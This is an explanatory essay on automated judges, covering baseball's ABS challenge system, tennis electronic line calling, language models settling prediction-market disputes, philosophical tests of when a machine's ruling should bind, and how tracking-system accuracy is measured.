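# AI systems as judges of disputes: accuracy, explanation, appeal and acceptance

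## What it means for a machine to rule on a dispute

An automated judge is a system whose output settles a dispute between people, or settles it unless someone objects. Tennis tournaments use cameras and software to decide whether a ball was out, and Major League Baseball (MLB) uses them to correct its umpires. Newer systems read text to check claims on social media, work out how a bet should pay out, or draft the decision in a contract case. Sport has used automated judges for about twenty years, while the text-reading systems have been in use for a few years at most.

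On 30 September 2026 an automated judge ended a baseball playoff game. Philadelphia led Atlanta 4–3 in the tenth inning, and its pitcher, Andrew Painter, needed one more strike to win. He threw a fastball past the batter, Dominic Smith. The umpire, Adam Beck, called it a ball, meaning that it had missed the strike zone, the area over home plate that a pitch must touch to count as a strike when the batter doesn't swing. Painter and his catcher, J.T. Realmuto, immediately asked for a check by the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS), the cameras that MLB introduced in regular-season games that year. ABS showed that the pitch had clipped the zone, so the call was changed to strike three and Smith was out, which ended the game (Fox Sports, *ABS Challenge Decides MLB Playoff Game For First Time*, 2026).

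That was a ruling, meaning a decision between disputing parties that they are expected to act on. It was a ruling whether or not Smith agreed with it, and even though Painter apparently didn't notice it. According to Sports Illustrated's *J.T. Realmuto Makes History With Game-Ending ABS Challenge*, he was walking back to the dugout during the check, and Realmuto thought he meant to go on pitching.

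A measurement has no binding force by itself. At the 2026 French Open, Casper Ruud had a set point against João Fonseca when a shout from the crowd stopped play. The chair umpire inspected the mark on the clay and ruled Fonseca's shot in. Television pictures from Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system, showed it out. Ruud lost that point, the next two and the set, as Tennis365 recounted in *Was Casper Ruud robbed on set point during defeat to Joao Fonseca?* The umpire's ruling stood because the French Open leaves line calls to human officials.

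Advice leaves the decision with whoever receives it. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator drafts awards (arbitrators' written decisions), but a human arbitrator may revise or reject the draft (Gorer, 2026, *AI Arbitration*). The draft is advice until that person signs it. A prediction is a guess about what a judge will decide, and it binds nobody. Realmuto made one when he asked for the check, and he admitted afterwards that Painter had looked surer than he was. Players are only moderately good at these predictions. They challenged 10,557 pitches in the 2026 season and won 5,686 times, or 54%, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*.

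A system's ruling can differ from its own measurement. On 30 May 2026 Tyler Soderstrom of the Athletics challenged a called strike against the New York Yankees. The usual graphic never appeared on the stadium screen. After a delay the umpire, Beck, announced that the system had confirmed the strike, and the Athletics lost a challenge. The replay on MLB's website put the pitch 0.8 inches below the zone. The Athletics' manager, Mark Kotsay, saw this on a tablet and went out to argue, but he could not get the challenge back, according to Hindustan Times' *Athletics get wrong end of an apparent ABS mistake against the Yankees*. CBS Sports, in *ABS malfunction?* (2026), guessed that the system had failed and that the review had fallen back on Beck's original call. Whatever the cause, the pitch counted as a strike in that game because the ruling was what came through the umpire's earpiece.

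### The parts of a ruling

Any ruling has a question, a standard, evidence, a decision, reasons, a remedy and some way to object. Painter's pitch is worth examining part by part, because a machine may handle one part very well while another is still left to people or to nobody.

The only question was whether any part of the ball touched the strike zone, not whether the pitch was hittable or Beck had been consistent that evening. MLB (2025) defined the zone as an upright rectangle over the middle of home plate, 17 inches wide, with its top at 53.5% of the batter's height and its bottom at 27%. The ruling therefore depends on the batter's height as well as the pitch's location. The day before Painter's game, Atlanta's Ozzie Albies won the first ABS challenge in playoff history over a pitch 2.5 inches too high, and Heavy's *Braves' Ozzie Albies Makes Playoff Baseball History* (2026) pointed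 out that being short may have helped him. He is 5 feet 7 inches tall, so the top of his zone is about 35.8 inches above the ground. For a batter of 6 feet 4 inches, it is about 40.7 inches, and the same pitch would have been a strike.

Writing a standard that a machine can apply often means changing the standard. Umpire Scorecards, a site that grades umpires, took this view of baseball's automated ball-strike system in *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026). It now grades umpires against the machine's zone, because a zone that can overturn an umpire is the working definition of a strike. A 2026 World Series game ended on a similar problem, a "check swing" in which the umpires ruled that Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz had swung at a pitch when he was trying to hold back. No one could challenge that call. Some minor leagues do allow such challenges, and they count a swing only if the bat reaches a 45-degree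 angle. FanSided's *Yandy Diaz's game-ending check swing is a launching point* (2026) argued that Díaz had swung as baseball customarily understands it, but probably not by the 45-degree test. If that's right, using the machine would have reversed the result even though the umpires had seen the swing correctly.

The only evidence on Painter's pitch was the path of the ball, and the decision was one word. The explanation was a picture of the ball against the zone, which was minimal but complete because it showed everything the decision was based on. In Soderstrom's case the picture was missing, so the players had only the word "confirmed".

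The remedy is what follows from the decision. Here a ball was changed to a strike, which automatically made an out and ended the game. In other cases, a person must still decide what is fair after the machine has determined where the ball went. Suppose a runner is stealing a base during the pitch, and the catcher stops playing because he hears the umpire call ball four. If the cameras then overturn that call, the umpire may send the runner back, according to ESPN's *MLB unveils ABS challenge system guidelines for 2026 season* (2026).

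Two kinds of objection need separate names. A challenge is a party's request that a machine check a human official's call. An appeal is a request that someone else reconsider a machine's ruling. Baseball players have about two seconds to make a challenge, according to KTVU's *Robot umpires coming to MLB in 2026 under new challenge system*. MLB's announced rules include no appeal from the cameras' rulings, and Kotsay's walk onto the field shows what happens when someone objects anyway.

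### Two kinds of machine

Tracking systems measure the ball's path. Cameras at fixed, known positions film the ball many times a second. Software finds the ball in each image and combines the camera angles to calculate its path in three dimensions. It then computes where the path meets the court or the rectangle over home plate, and compares that point with the boundary. In tennis, the ball is in if it touches any part of the line. The *Player Analysis Technology Approval Report* (2025) from the ITF, tennis's world governing body, examines one such system with eight cameras, four servers that process the images, and two workstations that make the calls and draw the bounce.

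A line-calling system may review a ball only when someone requests it, or it may call every ball live. Under the definition in the ITF's *ELC Evaluation Procedures* (2026), a live system announces only the balls that are out. Silence therefore means "in", so players cannot tell from silence alone whether a ball was in or the system has stopped working. At Wimbledon in 2025, the tournament's first year without line judges, Sonay Kartal hit a ball long against Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and no call came because someone had accidentally switched the system off. The umpire had the point replayed, and Pavlyuchenkova lost it. The BBC's *Why don't we trust technology in sport?* reports that Wimbledon has 50 operators behind its twelve cameras per court, so "the machine" partly consists of people. The club also maintains that AI does not directly officiate, although AI helps to analyse the footage.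 For this section, whether a system's output settles the point matters more than what the system is called.

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and then to follow instructions and work through problems in steps. To get a judgment, someone gives the model the question, the standard and the evidence, mostly as text, though some models also search for evidence themselves. The model then generates its answer, including the verdict, a fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on everything before it.

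Because a language model does nothing like measuring a distance, it can take up questions no camera could, such as whether a contractor had a good excuse for finishing late. For the same reason, its verdict may change if someone rewords the case or runs it again. The reasons it prints are more text from the same process, and they may or may not reflect how it reached the verdict. The picture of Painter's pitch, by contrast, is drawn from the numbers that decided the call.

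### Where machines rule in late 2026

Tennis has gone furthest in letting machines make the calls. The French Open is the only one of the four Grand Slams without electronic line calling, according to Hindustan Times' *French Open boss rejects electronic line-calling despite Casper Ruud controversy*. In May 2026 the United States Tennis Association (USTA) announced that it would put the technology on every match court of its lower-tier professional hard-court events, of which there are 67 this year. The machine's call is generally final, because tour rules forbid the chair umpire to overrule it. Tennis Canada's *Review Electronic Line Calling Procedures for Players* (2026), written for its junior championships, makes the machine's decision on a review "final and not appealable", and lets the original call stand if the system cannot produce a decision. In baseball the umpire still calls every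 pitch, and the camera system's decision is final only on the four or so pitches per game that players challenge.

The text-reading systems have less authority. On the social network X, users tag the AI assistant Grok in a public thread and ask whether a post is true, or which side of an argument is right. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 of these exchanges from spring 2025 and classed 17.8% as requests to verify something. Grok's replies are advice, and become rulings only where the people arguing have agreed to accept them. On a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, somebody has to decide whether it did, and a language model can compare news reports with the wording of the contract. Whether its answer is final depends on the market's rules, in particular on whether traders get time to dispute it before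 the payout. In small construction arbitrations decided on documents alone, the AI Arbitrator's draft is not final, because a person must issue the award.

### Errors, fairness and deference

Testing any of these systems requires ground truth, which is the right answer to a question, established independently of the judge being tested. Agreement with a human expert does not establish ground truth, because the expert and the system may both be wrong. Umpire Scorecards can use the ABS zone to grade umpires, but grading ABS itself requires some other record of where the ball went.

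A judge can err by upholding a wrong claim or by rejecting a right one. If the website's replay was correct, the pitch Soderstrom challenged was a ball, and the system wrongly rejected his claim. If the cameras had misplaced Painter's pitch by a fraction of an inch, the system would have upheld a wrong claim, and Atlanta would have lost its last chance on a pitch that was actually a ball. An overall accuracy figure combines the two kinds of error, so it doesn't show whom each kind harmed.

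Rules for handling doubtful cases reduce one kind of error but increase another. In baseball's older video review, which covers questions such as whether a runner reached base in time, the original call stands unless there is clear and convincing video evidence against it. Calls stood under this rule in 367 of 1,294 team challenges in 2026, or 28%, by KSL's count. The rule helps prevent wrong challenges from being upheld, but it also causes some right ones to be rejected. ABS seems to have no such rule; Umpire Scorecards could find no margin of error in the system. Realmuto has said that umpires dislike losing a call by less than a tenth of an inch, and their complaint is reasonable. When a pitch's distance from the edge of the strike zone is smaller than the system's measuring error, the ruling is close to a coin toss, yet the screen shows it like any other.

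Procedural justice is the fairness people see in how a decision was reached, regardless of who won. During her Wimbledon match against Kartal, Pavlyuchenkova told the umpire that the game had been stolen from her and wondered aloud whether Kartal's being British had something to do with it. Pavlyuchenkova went on to win the match, but that did not resolve her complaint, which was about how the point was handled.

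Deference means adopting a judge's ruling in place of one's own view, while compliance means only acting in accordance with it. In the early years of Hawk-Eye reviews, Roger Federer repeatedly lost challenges and could not believe that his eyes had been wrong. He complied by playing on under the rulings, but he did not defer. Someone who changes their mind after reading a Grok reply has deferred without being obliged to do anything. A sports league can function with compliance alone, but a fact-checking system achieves nothing if nobody defers to it.

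### Accurate, entitled, accepted

People who argue about automated judges tend to conflate three questions: whether the judge is accurate, whether it is entitled to decide, and whether the people concerned will accept its decisions. Evidence on one question is weak evidence on the others.

A machine's entitlement to rule on a dispute comes from an agreement to use it, and doesn't depend on its accuracy. ABS was voted in by a committee of six owners, four active players and one umpire, under an arrangement the league had negotiated with the players' union. According to MLB, the players strongly preferred challenges to having the machine call every pitch, and this shaped the design. The AI Arbitrator can rule on a case only if both parties opt in. Hawk-Eye's pictures at the French Open had no such backing, and greater accuracy would not have given them any. The system was probably wrong when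 it signalled Beck to confirm Soderstrom's strike, but it was fully entitled to do so.

People may not accept a ruling even when it is accurate. Wimbledon's chief executive, Sally Bolton, answered the complaints of 2025 by insisting that the tournament had the most accurate officiating possible. She may well have been right, but Pavlyuchenkova was bothered by something else. Gina Neff, a Cambridge professor, told the BBC that "what's the right call might not feel like the fair call". Gorer argues that the legitimacy of arbitration rests partly on whether the parties perceive the judgment as careful and independent, and not just on speed and cost. This is true, but "legitimacy" there covers both the machine's entitlement to rule and the parties' acceptance of its rulings, which need different remedies. Better explanations won't supply consent that the parties never gave, and asking parties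 who did consent to sign again won't do much to restore their trust in the results.

The French Open's director, Amélie Mauresmo, addressed accuracy, authority and acceptance when she defended her human officials after the Ruud match. She said the machine was not 100 per cent reliable on clay. That tells us little until someone compares it with line judges on the same surface, since they aren't 100 per cent reliable either. She was entitled to keep the line judges, because Grand Slam tournaments may decide the matter for themselves. She reported no real feedback in favour of a change, although both professional tours have called for machine rulings at red-clay events. The former player Lucas Pouille suggested that the tournament could keep the line judges if it must, but stop showing the Hawk-Eye pictures. That might well reduce the arguments, but the umpires would still make the same mistakes.

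## Deciding whether a dispute is fit for a machine to settle

How well a machine can settle a dispute depends largely on what the two sides disagree about. They may disagree about a measurement, what the record shows, how a rule applies to facts they both accept, or what is fair or valuable. In baseball, cameras can settle where a ball went, but people had to decide where the strike zone ought to be before cameras could be used to make any calls.

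### Sorting a dispute

To sort a dispute, write down the exact question that the ruling has to answer, and then ask what would end the argument.

1. Suppose both sides had a perfect instrument reading. If they would then stop arguing, the dispute is over a measurement.
2. If not, suppose they also had a complete and honest record of what happened. If that would end it, the dispute is over the record.
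3. If not, suppose they also had an agreed definition of every word in the rule. If that would end it, the dispute is over how the rule applies.
4. If they would still be arguing, the dispute is over what is fair or valuable.

The dispute over Andrew Painter's playoff pitch was about a measurement. Baseball had already defined the strike zone, so an exact reading of the ball's path was enough to settle it.

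One example of a dispute over the record is a bet on Polymarket, a prediction market, about whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February 2026. Traders had put more than $115 million on it. Days after the deadline, nobody had been paid because traders were still arguing over the timeline of the attack, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026). No instrument had recorded when Khamenei died, but a reliable time of death would have ended most of the argument.

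The 2026 Super Bowl produced a dispute over how a rule applies. Traders had bet about $57 million on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" there. She appeared briefly in the background of the halftime show, dancing and mouthing the lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket decided that this was a performance and paid "Yes". Its rival Kalshi had a rule that dancing without singing or playing an instrument did not count, as the law firm Steptoe recounts. Under that rule, the outcome depended on a fact, whether she had sung, and Kalshi found the answer unclear. It used its discretion to settle at the last traded price, so twenty "No" contracts paid $14.80 instead of the usual $20 or nothing.

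Whether it was right to pay both sides is a dispute over fairness. One trader who had backed "Yes" complained to the federal regulator and asked for about $3,700. Better footage might not have satisfied someone who objected to the discretion itself. A few seconds of dancing raised three different kinds of question, and a system that could answer one might not have helped with the others.

Sorting disputes in advance is hard. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket bets, half of which had ended in dispute, and asked which ones would. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows only that four models from 2024 and 2025 couldn't reliably predict disputes from the rules, which doesn't establish the paper's broader conclusion that disputes come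 mainly from events and not from the wording. Still, the result is a good reason to sort a dispute again once it has arisen.

### How baseball turned a rule into a measurement

Before 2026, baseball had at least three strike zones. The rulebook zone ran from the midpoint between the batter's shoulders and the top of his trousers down to just below the kneecap, as he stood ready to swing. The league graded umpires on another zone, which began one and a half ball widths above the belt buckle and had an inch of tolerance at the top and bottom. The zone umpires actually called was closer to an oval, and it shrank when the pitcher was ahead in the count and grew when he was behind. The players' union, the MLBPA, compares these with the proposed rectangular zone in *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison*, a document it prepared for its members.

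A machine that calls balls and strikes in baseball needs a single definition of the strike zone, and every definition tested helped either batters or pitchers. In 2022 the minor-league tests used a zone 19 inches wide. When the league narrowed it to 17 inches, the width of the plate, walks increased. The top was at 51% of the batter's height, but pitchers complained, and the league raised it to 53.5% in 2024, KTVU reported. The bottom moved from 28% to 27%. These are percentages of standing height, so crouching no longer makes a batter's zone smaller. Independent testers measure the players without their cleats, and a research institute checks the results for signs of cheating.

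The depth of the strike zone caused trouble too. The rulebook describes a solid box above the plate, but when the league tested a three-dimensional zone, curving pitches that only nicked its edges counted as strikes. A flat zone at the front of the plate was no better, because slow curveballs clipped it and then landed in the dirt. According to the league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), no one who watches baseball would agree that those were strikes. The league settled on a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, instead of the rulebook's solid box, because its calls were closer to what people expected.

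The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robot umpire challenge system could be tested next spring training* (2024) reported that in July 2024 the baseball commissioner, Rob Manfred, called the tracking of the ball's path "pluperfect", accurate to a hundredth of an inch, but said that "technical issues surrounding the definition of the strike zone" remained. Defining the zone is less a technical problem than a choice people have to make, because pitchers and hitters want different answers and a camera cannot determine whether a pitch at 52% of a batter's height ought to be a strike.

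The choice affected the game well beyond the challenged pitches. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How* (2026) compared calls made up to 25 April in 2025 and 2026, and defined the zone's edge as the line where umpires call half of pitches strikes. For a six-foot batter, the zone had shrunk from about 454 square inches to 439. Restoring the original calls on challenged pitches made almost no difference to this result, so the umpires had changed what they called. Walks rose from 8.4% of plate appearances in 2025 to 9.6% early in 2026, according to Fox News' *MLB's new automated strike zone has created a massive unintended consequence* (2026). Cold weather probably explains part of the rise, as KAFE pointed out, because pitchers are usually wilder in March and April.

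Baseball's official rules do not define a checked swing, but the sport may adopt a definition. A minor-league test used a 45-degree limit, which matches the angle of the foul lines. In the league that allowed challenges under this test, batters' rate of swinging and missing at breaking balls fell from 33.7% to 31.1%, according to KSL's *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?* (2026). One general manager wants a slightly different angle. A machine could apply any angle equally well, so its accuracy is not a reason to choose one angle over another.

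### Zelenskyy's suit

In February 2025 a reporter at the White House asked Volodymyr Zelenskyy why he wasn't wearing a suit. He replied that he would wear a *kostium* when the war was over. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* explains that the Ukrainian word can mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit as well as a suit. Polymarket then took bets on whether he would wear a suit, and traders treated "Yes" largely as a bet on peace.

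The disputed Polymarket bet covered 22 May to 30 June 2025 and drew about $242 million in trading. It would pay "Yes" if authentic images showed Zelenskyy "wearing a suit", with "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source, according to the listing in Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* (2025). Polymarket did not define "suit". On 24 June Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Protos' *Polymarket's $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* lists the BBC, Reuters and the New York Post among the outlets that called the outfit a suit. Polymarket announced on 1 July that no consensus of credible reporting had confirmed that he wore one. People who had bet on "No" pointed to the stylised jacket and the missing tie. DL News reported that they also had a precedent, an earlier bet that had paid "No" on a similar outfit. After holders of a crypto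 token voted, the disputed bet also paid "No".

Everyone was looking at the same photographs, so the dispute was over how the rule applied. "Suit" had two sensible readings. If it had its ordinary English meaning, the newspapers were good evidence and "Yes" should probably have won. If it meant the clothes that Zelenskyy had promised to put on after the war, "No" was at least as good an answer. The rule referred to credible reporting, but that didn't help much because journalists writing about a summit weren't trying to apply either definition.

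A language model can give a verdict on such a question, and may well give the same one every time, but that doesn't show that the verdict is right. When Wen and colleagues had five models re-decide 259 disputed bets, the best matched the token holders' result 89.58% of the time and the worst 71.43%. The study treated the token holders' result as the correct answer, so a model that sided with the BBC about the suit would be marked wrong.

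The rules shown by Struct for a later Polymarket bet required a "Western-style suit and tie". They defined this as a jacket, trousers, dress shirt and necktie, and excluded formal military attire of the kind Zelenskyy had worn before. Anyone can check a photograph for a necktie, so most of the old argument became a question about what the record shows. As in baseball, though, the new rule also changed the question, because many men wear suits without ties.

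### Who won in Venezuela

Polymarket's bet on the Venezuelan presidential election of July 2024 named two sources for settling it, and they conflicted, though the question had looked like a simple matter of record. The primary source was "official information from Venezuela", but a consensus of credible reporting would "also suffice". The electoral council, which was aligned with President Nicolás Maduro, declared that he had won by about 51% to 44%. GZERO Media's *Who actually won in Venezuela?* reported that the opposition and several foreign leaders rejected this result, and that exit polls indicated that he had lost. Within days the United States government declared the opposition's Edmundo González the winner.

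Polymarket paid out on González, with $6.15 million at stake. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024), an essay written during the dispute, leaned towards paying on Maduro because the primary source named him the winner, though it found the wording unclear. Two other forecasting sites had asked nearly the same question. Manifold had promised to go by whomever the electoral council declared the winner, so there was nothing to argue about. Metaculus had used the council's results "or other credible sources", wording much like Polymarket's, but decided for Maduro.

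A full and honest count of the ballots would not have ended this argument, because some traders thought they were betting on the votes and others on the declaration. They disagreed about how the rule applied, specifically which source prevails when two conflict. That disagreement rested partly on a question of value. The essay raises the concern that Maduro could cite a payout in his favour as proof of a fair win, and some people would refuse to pay on a fraudulent declaration whatever the rule was. A model told to read the news and settle the bet would have had to choose between these positions, probably while appearing to report a fact.

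The usual fix is to name a source and a fallback. For the 2024 American election, Polymarket required the Associated Press, Fox and NBC all to call the same winner, and otherwise would wait for the inauguration, Fortune (2024) reported. A machine could easily apply that rule. But the result from a named source can still differ from what people cared about. Maduro was in office until his capture in January 2026, according to Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened* (2026), so Polymarket's 2024 payout was wrong for anyone who had wanted to forecast who would govern Venezuela.

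A source may also be late or corrupted. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* (2025) describes a bet on when a US government shutdown would end, which was settled by an official web page. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the page didn't change until the 13th, so people who had correctly picked the 12th lost. In another case, someone allegedly edited an online map used to settle a bet on territory in Ukraine. A machine that read either source perfectly would have reached the same result.

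Disputes like these are rare. Wen and colleagues found 558 among 140,582 bets on Polymarket, or about 0.4%. A good reply in the essay is that bets settle cleanly when everyone already agrees about what happened, and that an independent ruling is worth most when they don't. A machine's record on easy cases is therefore poor evidence for using it on hard ones.

### Raz: when following a ruling makes sense

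The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a general test for when people should treat someone else's decision as binding. He argued that an authority is justified if following it would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than relying on your own judgment would, except where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. For example, a matchmaker might choose your spouse better than you would and still have no authority over whom you marry. Raz defended a modified version of this "service conception" in *The Problem of Authority*.

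Raz also thought that a ruling must be usable without reopening the argument. His example is an arbitrator between two farmers who are dividing land. Philosophical Disquisitions (2013), a philosophy blog, explains that telling them to divide the land fairly is useless because they were arguing about what is fair. They could follow an instruction to split it midway between the boundary fences. A chatbot that lists the ways an outfit does and doesn't resemble a suit hasn't given a usable ruling, even if the list is sensible.

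A machine can easily pass Raz's test in disputes over measurements. The test compares the machine with the parties' own judgment, and a batter who wants a ball called is a poor judge of the pitch. A tracking system that has passed proper tests will give him a better answer than his eyes will. This justifies accepting the machine's reading of the pitch, but not setting the top of the strike zone at 53.5% of his height. A machine can also pass in disputes over the record, because the money traders have riding on the answer can bias their judgment. But there the result depends on the source as well as the machine reading it, and following a web page that is updated late doesn't help any of the parties do what they have reason to do.

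Vague rules are more difficult because there may be no correct answer that a machine could be better at finding. The parties may still need an answer, just as drivers need to know which side of the road to use. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist, makes roughly this case for AI judges in a16z crypto's essay. He would fix the exact model and its instructions when a bet opens so that traders could inspect them, and he argues that the model needs to be predictable but not perfect. Traders could even have tested the model on old photographs of Zelenskyy before betting. The publisher is a venture capital firm that invests in crypto, but the argument is reasonable for bets, which nobody has to make. It is much weaker for a builder whose payment depends on whether a delay was "excusable", because the builder needs the contract read correctly and a predictable reading could still be wrong.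 Predictability alone also doesn't justify using a machine, since a dictionary chosen in advance would do as well.

Raz's exception protects choices that lose their point when somebody else makes them. It doesn't keep machines out of every dispute about fairness, since his two farmers are arguing about fairness and he lets the arbitrator decide. The exception arguably does cover the shape of the strike zone, because the players and owners were deciding what game they wanted to play. A model that could predict which zone they would end up happiest with would be a useful adviser, but it shouldn't make the choice for them.

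### Volokh: judge the written opinion

Volokh (2019) argues in *Chief Justice Robots* that if a system reliably writes opinions we regard as sound, we should accept it as a judge without asking how it produced them. His test is a blind competition named after John Henry, the steel-driver in American folklore who raced a steam drill. The machine and perhaps ten human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts grades them without knowing who wrote which. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the average human it would replace. For a supreme court, that human is the average serious candidate for the court.

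In Volokh's proposal, a panel grades the machine on persuasiveness. The machine would write the best argument it could for each possible result and then pick the most persuasive. It would have to give reasons, because he expects that verdicts without them would not be credible. He would introduce the machine gradually, first having it write drafts for human judges, then letting it decide cases itself if the judges kept adopting its drafts.

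Testing whether a machine's opinions are persuasive is little help with questions about measurements or what the record shows. A well-written opinion that Khamenei died before midnight is worthless if he died after it. Volokh himself wants a different test for findings of fact.

The proposal is strongest for disputes over how a rule applies. In the suit case, an opinion could have stated what counts as a suit, dealt with the earlier ruling and explained why the newspapers did or didn't matter. A panel could then have compared it with what people wrote. But a good enough writer may be able to persuade a panel of either answer. Volokh responds that panellists who find the argument persuasive have concluded that the result is correct. They may still be mistaken, and a different panel reading the opposite opinion might have concluded the reverse. One could check this by having the same system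 argue both sides to separate panels. If it wins both times, the competition has measured how well the system writes rather than how well it judges.

The test proves even less about questions of value. It would show that a panel of experts found an argument for a 53.5% strike zone convincing, but pitchers who have to use that zone may reasonably question why the panel's opinion should settle the matter.

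### Someone to answer for the ruling

The philosopher John Tasioulas and others object that a ruling should come from someone accountable for it, who can give their own reasons, face questions from the losing side and take the blame for a mistake. A machine can print reasons, but blaming it achieves nothing. Volokh's test cannot meet this objection, because two identical opinions may differ in whether anyone is accountable for them.

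Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) makes a related objection in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He argues that even a system that perfectly predicted a good judge's decisions would get them from correlations in legal texts, not from the kind of rationale that makes a judicial decision valid. If so, better models would not help, because the fault would lie in the kind of process rather than its results. But he moves rather quickly from how a system computes to what it can base a decision on. A description of a judge's neurons would also leave out the judge's reasons. Even if he is wrong and a machine could reason impeccably, the demand for answerability would remain.

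When a machine settles a dispute by measurement, somebody only has to answer for the system. Pavlyuchenkova needed that when Wimbledon's system was off during her match, and the club could provide it without putting a person on every line. Disputes settled by consulting a record are similar, since somebody has to answer for choosing the source and for correcting it.

The objection has more force when a ruling picks one reading of a word at the loser's expense. The angry Kalshi trader could at least complain to a company, but token holders made the final decision on the suit bet, and they didn't owe anyone an explanation. The objection therefore applies to some human judges too. A company that adopted a machine's ruling, published reasons and defended them as its own would arguably answer it better than an anonymous vote does. The objection is strongest on questions of value. Pitchers could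 complain to the people who set the top of the strike zone, and those people moved it.

### A checklist

A machine should not make the final ruling if any of the following answers applies. Rewriting the question or changing the source can sometimes fix the first five problems, but the dispute then needs to be sorted again.

1. Do both sides accept the same written question? If one is arguing about votes and the other about a declaration, there is nothing yet to rule on.
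2. Do people agree on how the key words apply to awkward examples? Try a dancer without a microphone, or a suit without a tie. If sensible people split, define the word or give the case to a person.
3. Is there one named source, and a rule for when it is late, silent or contradicted? If not, the machine will be choosing the source itself.
4. Could someone with a stake in the result alter that source? If so, use another.
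5. If someone rewrote the standard to suit the machine, did the people bound by it agree to the new version? Agreeing to cameras is not the same as agreeing to 53.5%.
6. Can anyone check the machine against ground truth or, for a vague rule, in a blind comparison with the people it would replace? If not, there is no way to know whether following it makes anyone better off, and it should only advise.
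7. Will a named person or body explain the ruling, hear complaints and correct mistakes? If nobody will, the loser has no one to turn to.
8. Is this something that the parties ought to decide for themselves? If it is, the machine is the wrong judge even if it would choose better than they would.

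## Testing the accuracy of line-calling and pitch-tracking systems

A tester can check a line call by filming the bounce with a much faster camera beside the line. Tennis's governing bodies have run tests like this since 2004, so line-calling systems should be the easiest automated judges to assess, but most of the results are private. The public usually learns only a system's average error and that it passed. How useful that information is depends on how the system works.

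### How cameras produce a call

Before anyone plays, staff survey the court and store a model of it. Paul Hawkins, who invented Hawk-Eye, explained in The New York Sun's *Despite Doubters, Hawk-Eye Proves Its Worth* that courts are not all flat, so staff have to measure the height of the surface as well as the lines. Small height errors matter because the ball arrives at a shallow angle. If it comes down at 15 to 20 degrees and the real surface is 1 mm lower than the model, it lands about 3 mm further on than the system calculates.

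Wimbledon's cameras take 340 pictures a second, according to Ingenia's *Wimbledon's technology is on point* (2025). The cameras must all take each picture at the same instant. A serve at 150 km/h travels 4 mm in a ten-thousandth of a second, so if one camera were late by that much, the ball would have moved 4 mm since the other cameras recorded it. The cameras must also keep still. Hawk-Eye's *Electronic Line Calling Technology* (2016) lists wind, "and therefore camera wobble", among the conditions the company tests for, along with bright sun, shadows and floodlights.

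In each picture, the software picks out the ball's pixels and estimates where the ball's centre is. The ball appears as a fuzzy shape and may be blurred or partly hidden by a player, so this estimate is never exact.

A single image gives the ball's direction from the camera but not its distance. The software draws a line from each camera through the ball's centre and finds where the lines meet, which is called triangulation. In practice the lines narrowly miss one another, so the software chooses the point that fits them best. Any error in a camera's recorded position or angle moves that point. According to an article in The Conversation, this is a serious failing of the method, because the system has to infer the ball's position at the line to within millimetres from positions in a space that may be 50 metres long.

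The software then fits a curve through the ball's successive positions. At 340 pictures a second, a ball travelling at 150 km/h moves 12 cm between pictures. There is probably no picture of the moment it lands, so the software has to extend the curve to the ground.

A line-calling system must also estimate the shape of the contact mark. A ball flattens when it hits the court, and a harder impact usually flattens it more, so a fast ball can touch a line that a slow one would have missed. The ball then slides or rolls before leaving the ground. The contact lasts less than a hundredth of a second, according to the ITF's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), and the amount of sliding depends on speed, angle, spin and surface.

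Finally, the computer compares the mark with the stored line, which has a perfectly sharp edge, whereas the real line is paint on grass or a hard court. In *You cannot be serious!* (2008), the Cardiff University sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that neither a painted line nor a furry ball has an edge that anyone could define to a millimetre.

People can also get the setup wrong. The LTA, which governs British tennis, warns that an operator has to select the correct service box and start the tracking before every serve. At Wimbledon in 2025, the system announced "fault" when Taylor Fritz hit a good forehand, because it had not reset after his first serve, as Sky Sports' *Wimbledon* (2025) reported. An average error in millimetres doesn't capture failures like this or the accidental shutdown during Pavlyuchenkova's match.

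Baseball's ABS uses the same Hawk-Eye tracking, according to MLB's *ABS Dashboard* (2026). A pitch crosses the plate in the air, so the system doesn't have to estimate a contact mark. But a one-inch error in the batter's measured height would move the top of the strike zone by more than half an inch (about 14 mm).

### What an average error of 2.2 mm means

Hawk-Eye's stated average error has varied. Its website gave 3.6 mm in 2008, while its 2016 brochure gave 2.6 mm for the ITF's tests in 2006. In *Out! Goal! The ball was in! But could Hawk-Eye get it wrong?* (The Conversation), Collins reported a later claim of 2.2 mm.

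The 2.2 mm figure is the average distance, in any direction, between the system's landing point and the true one over all the test bounces. It doesn't show how often the gap was as large as 8 mm, whether the errors tended towards "in" or "out", or whether they were larger on serves than on lobs. Collins and Evans suspected that errors are largest along the ball's direction of travel. That would matter most at the baseline and service line, which the ball crosses nearly head-on.

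A system's average error does not give the chance of a wrong call, because that also depends on how close the ball lands to the line. A 6 mm error does not change the call on a ball that landed 50 mm inside the line, but a 2 mm error can reverse the call on a ball that was 1 mm in.

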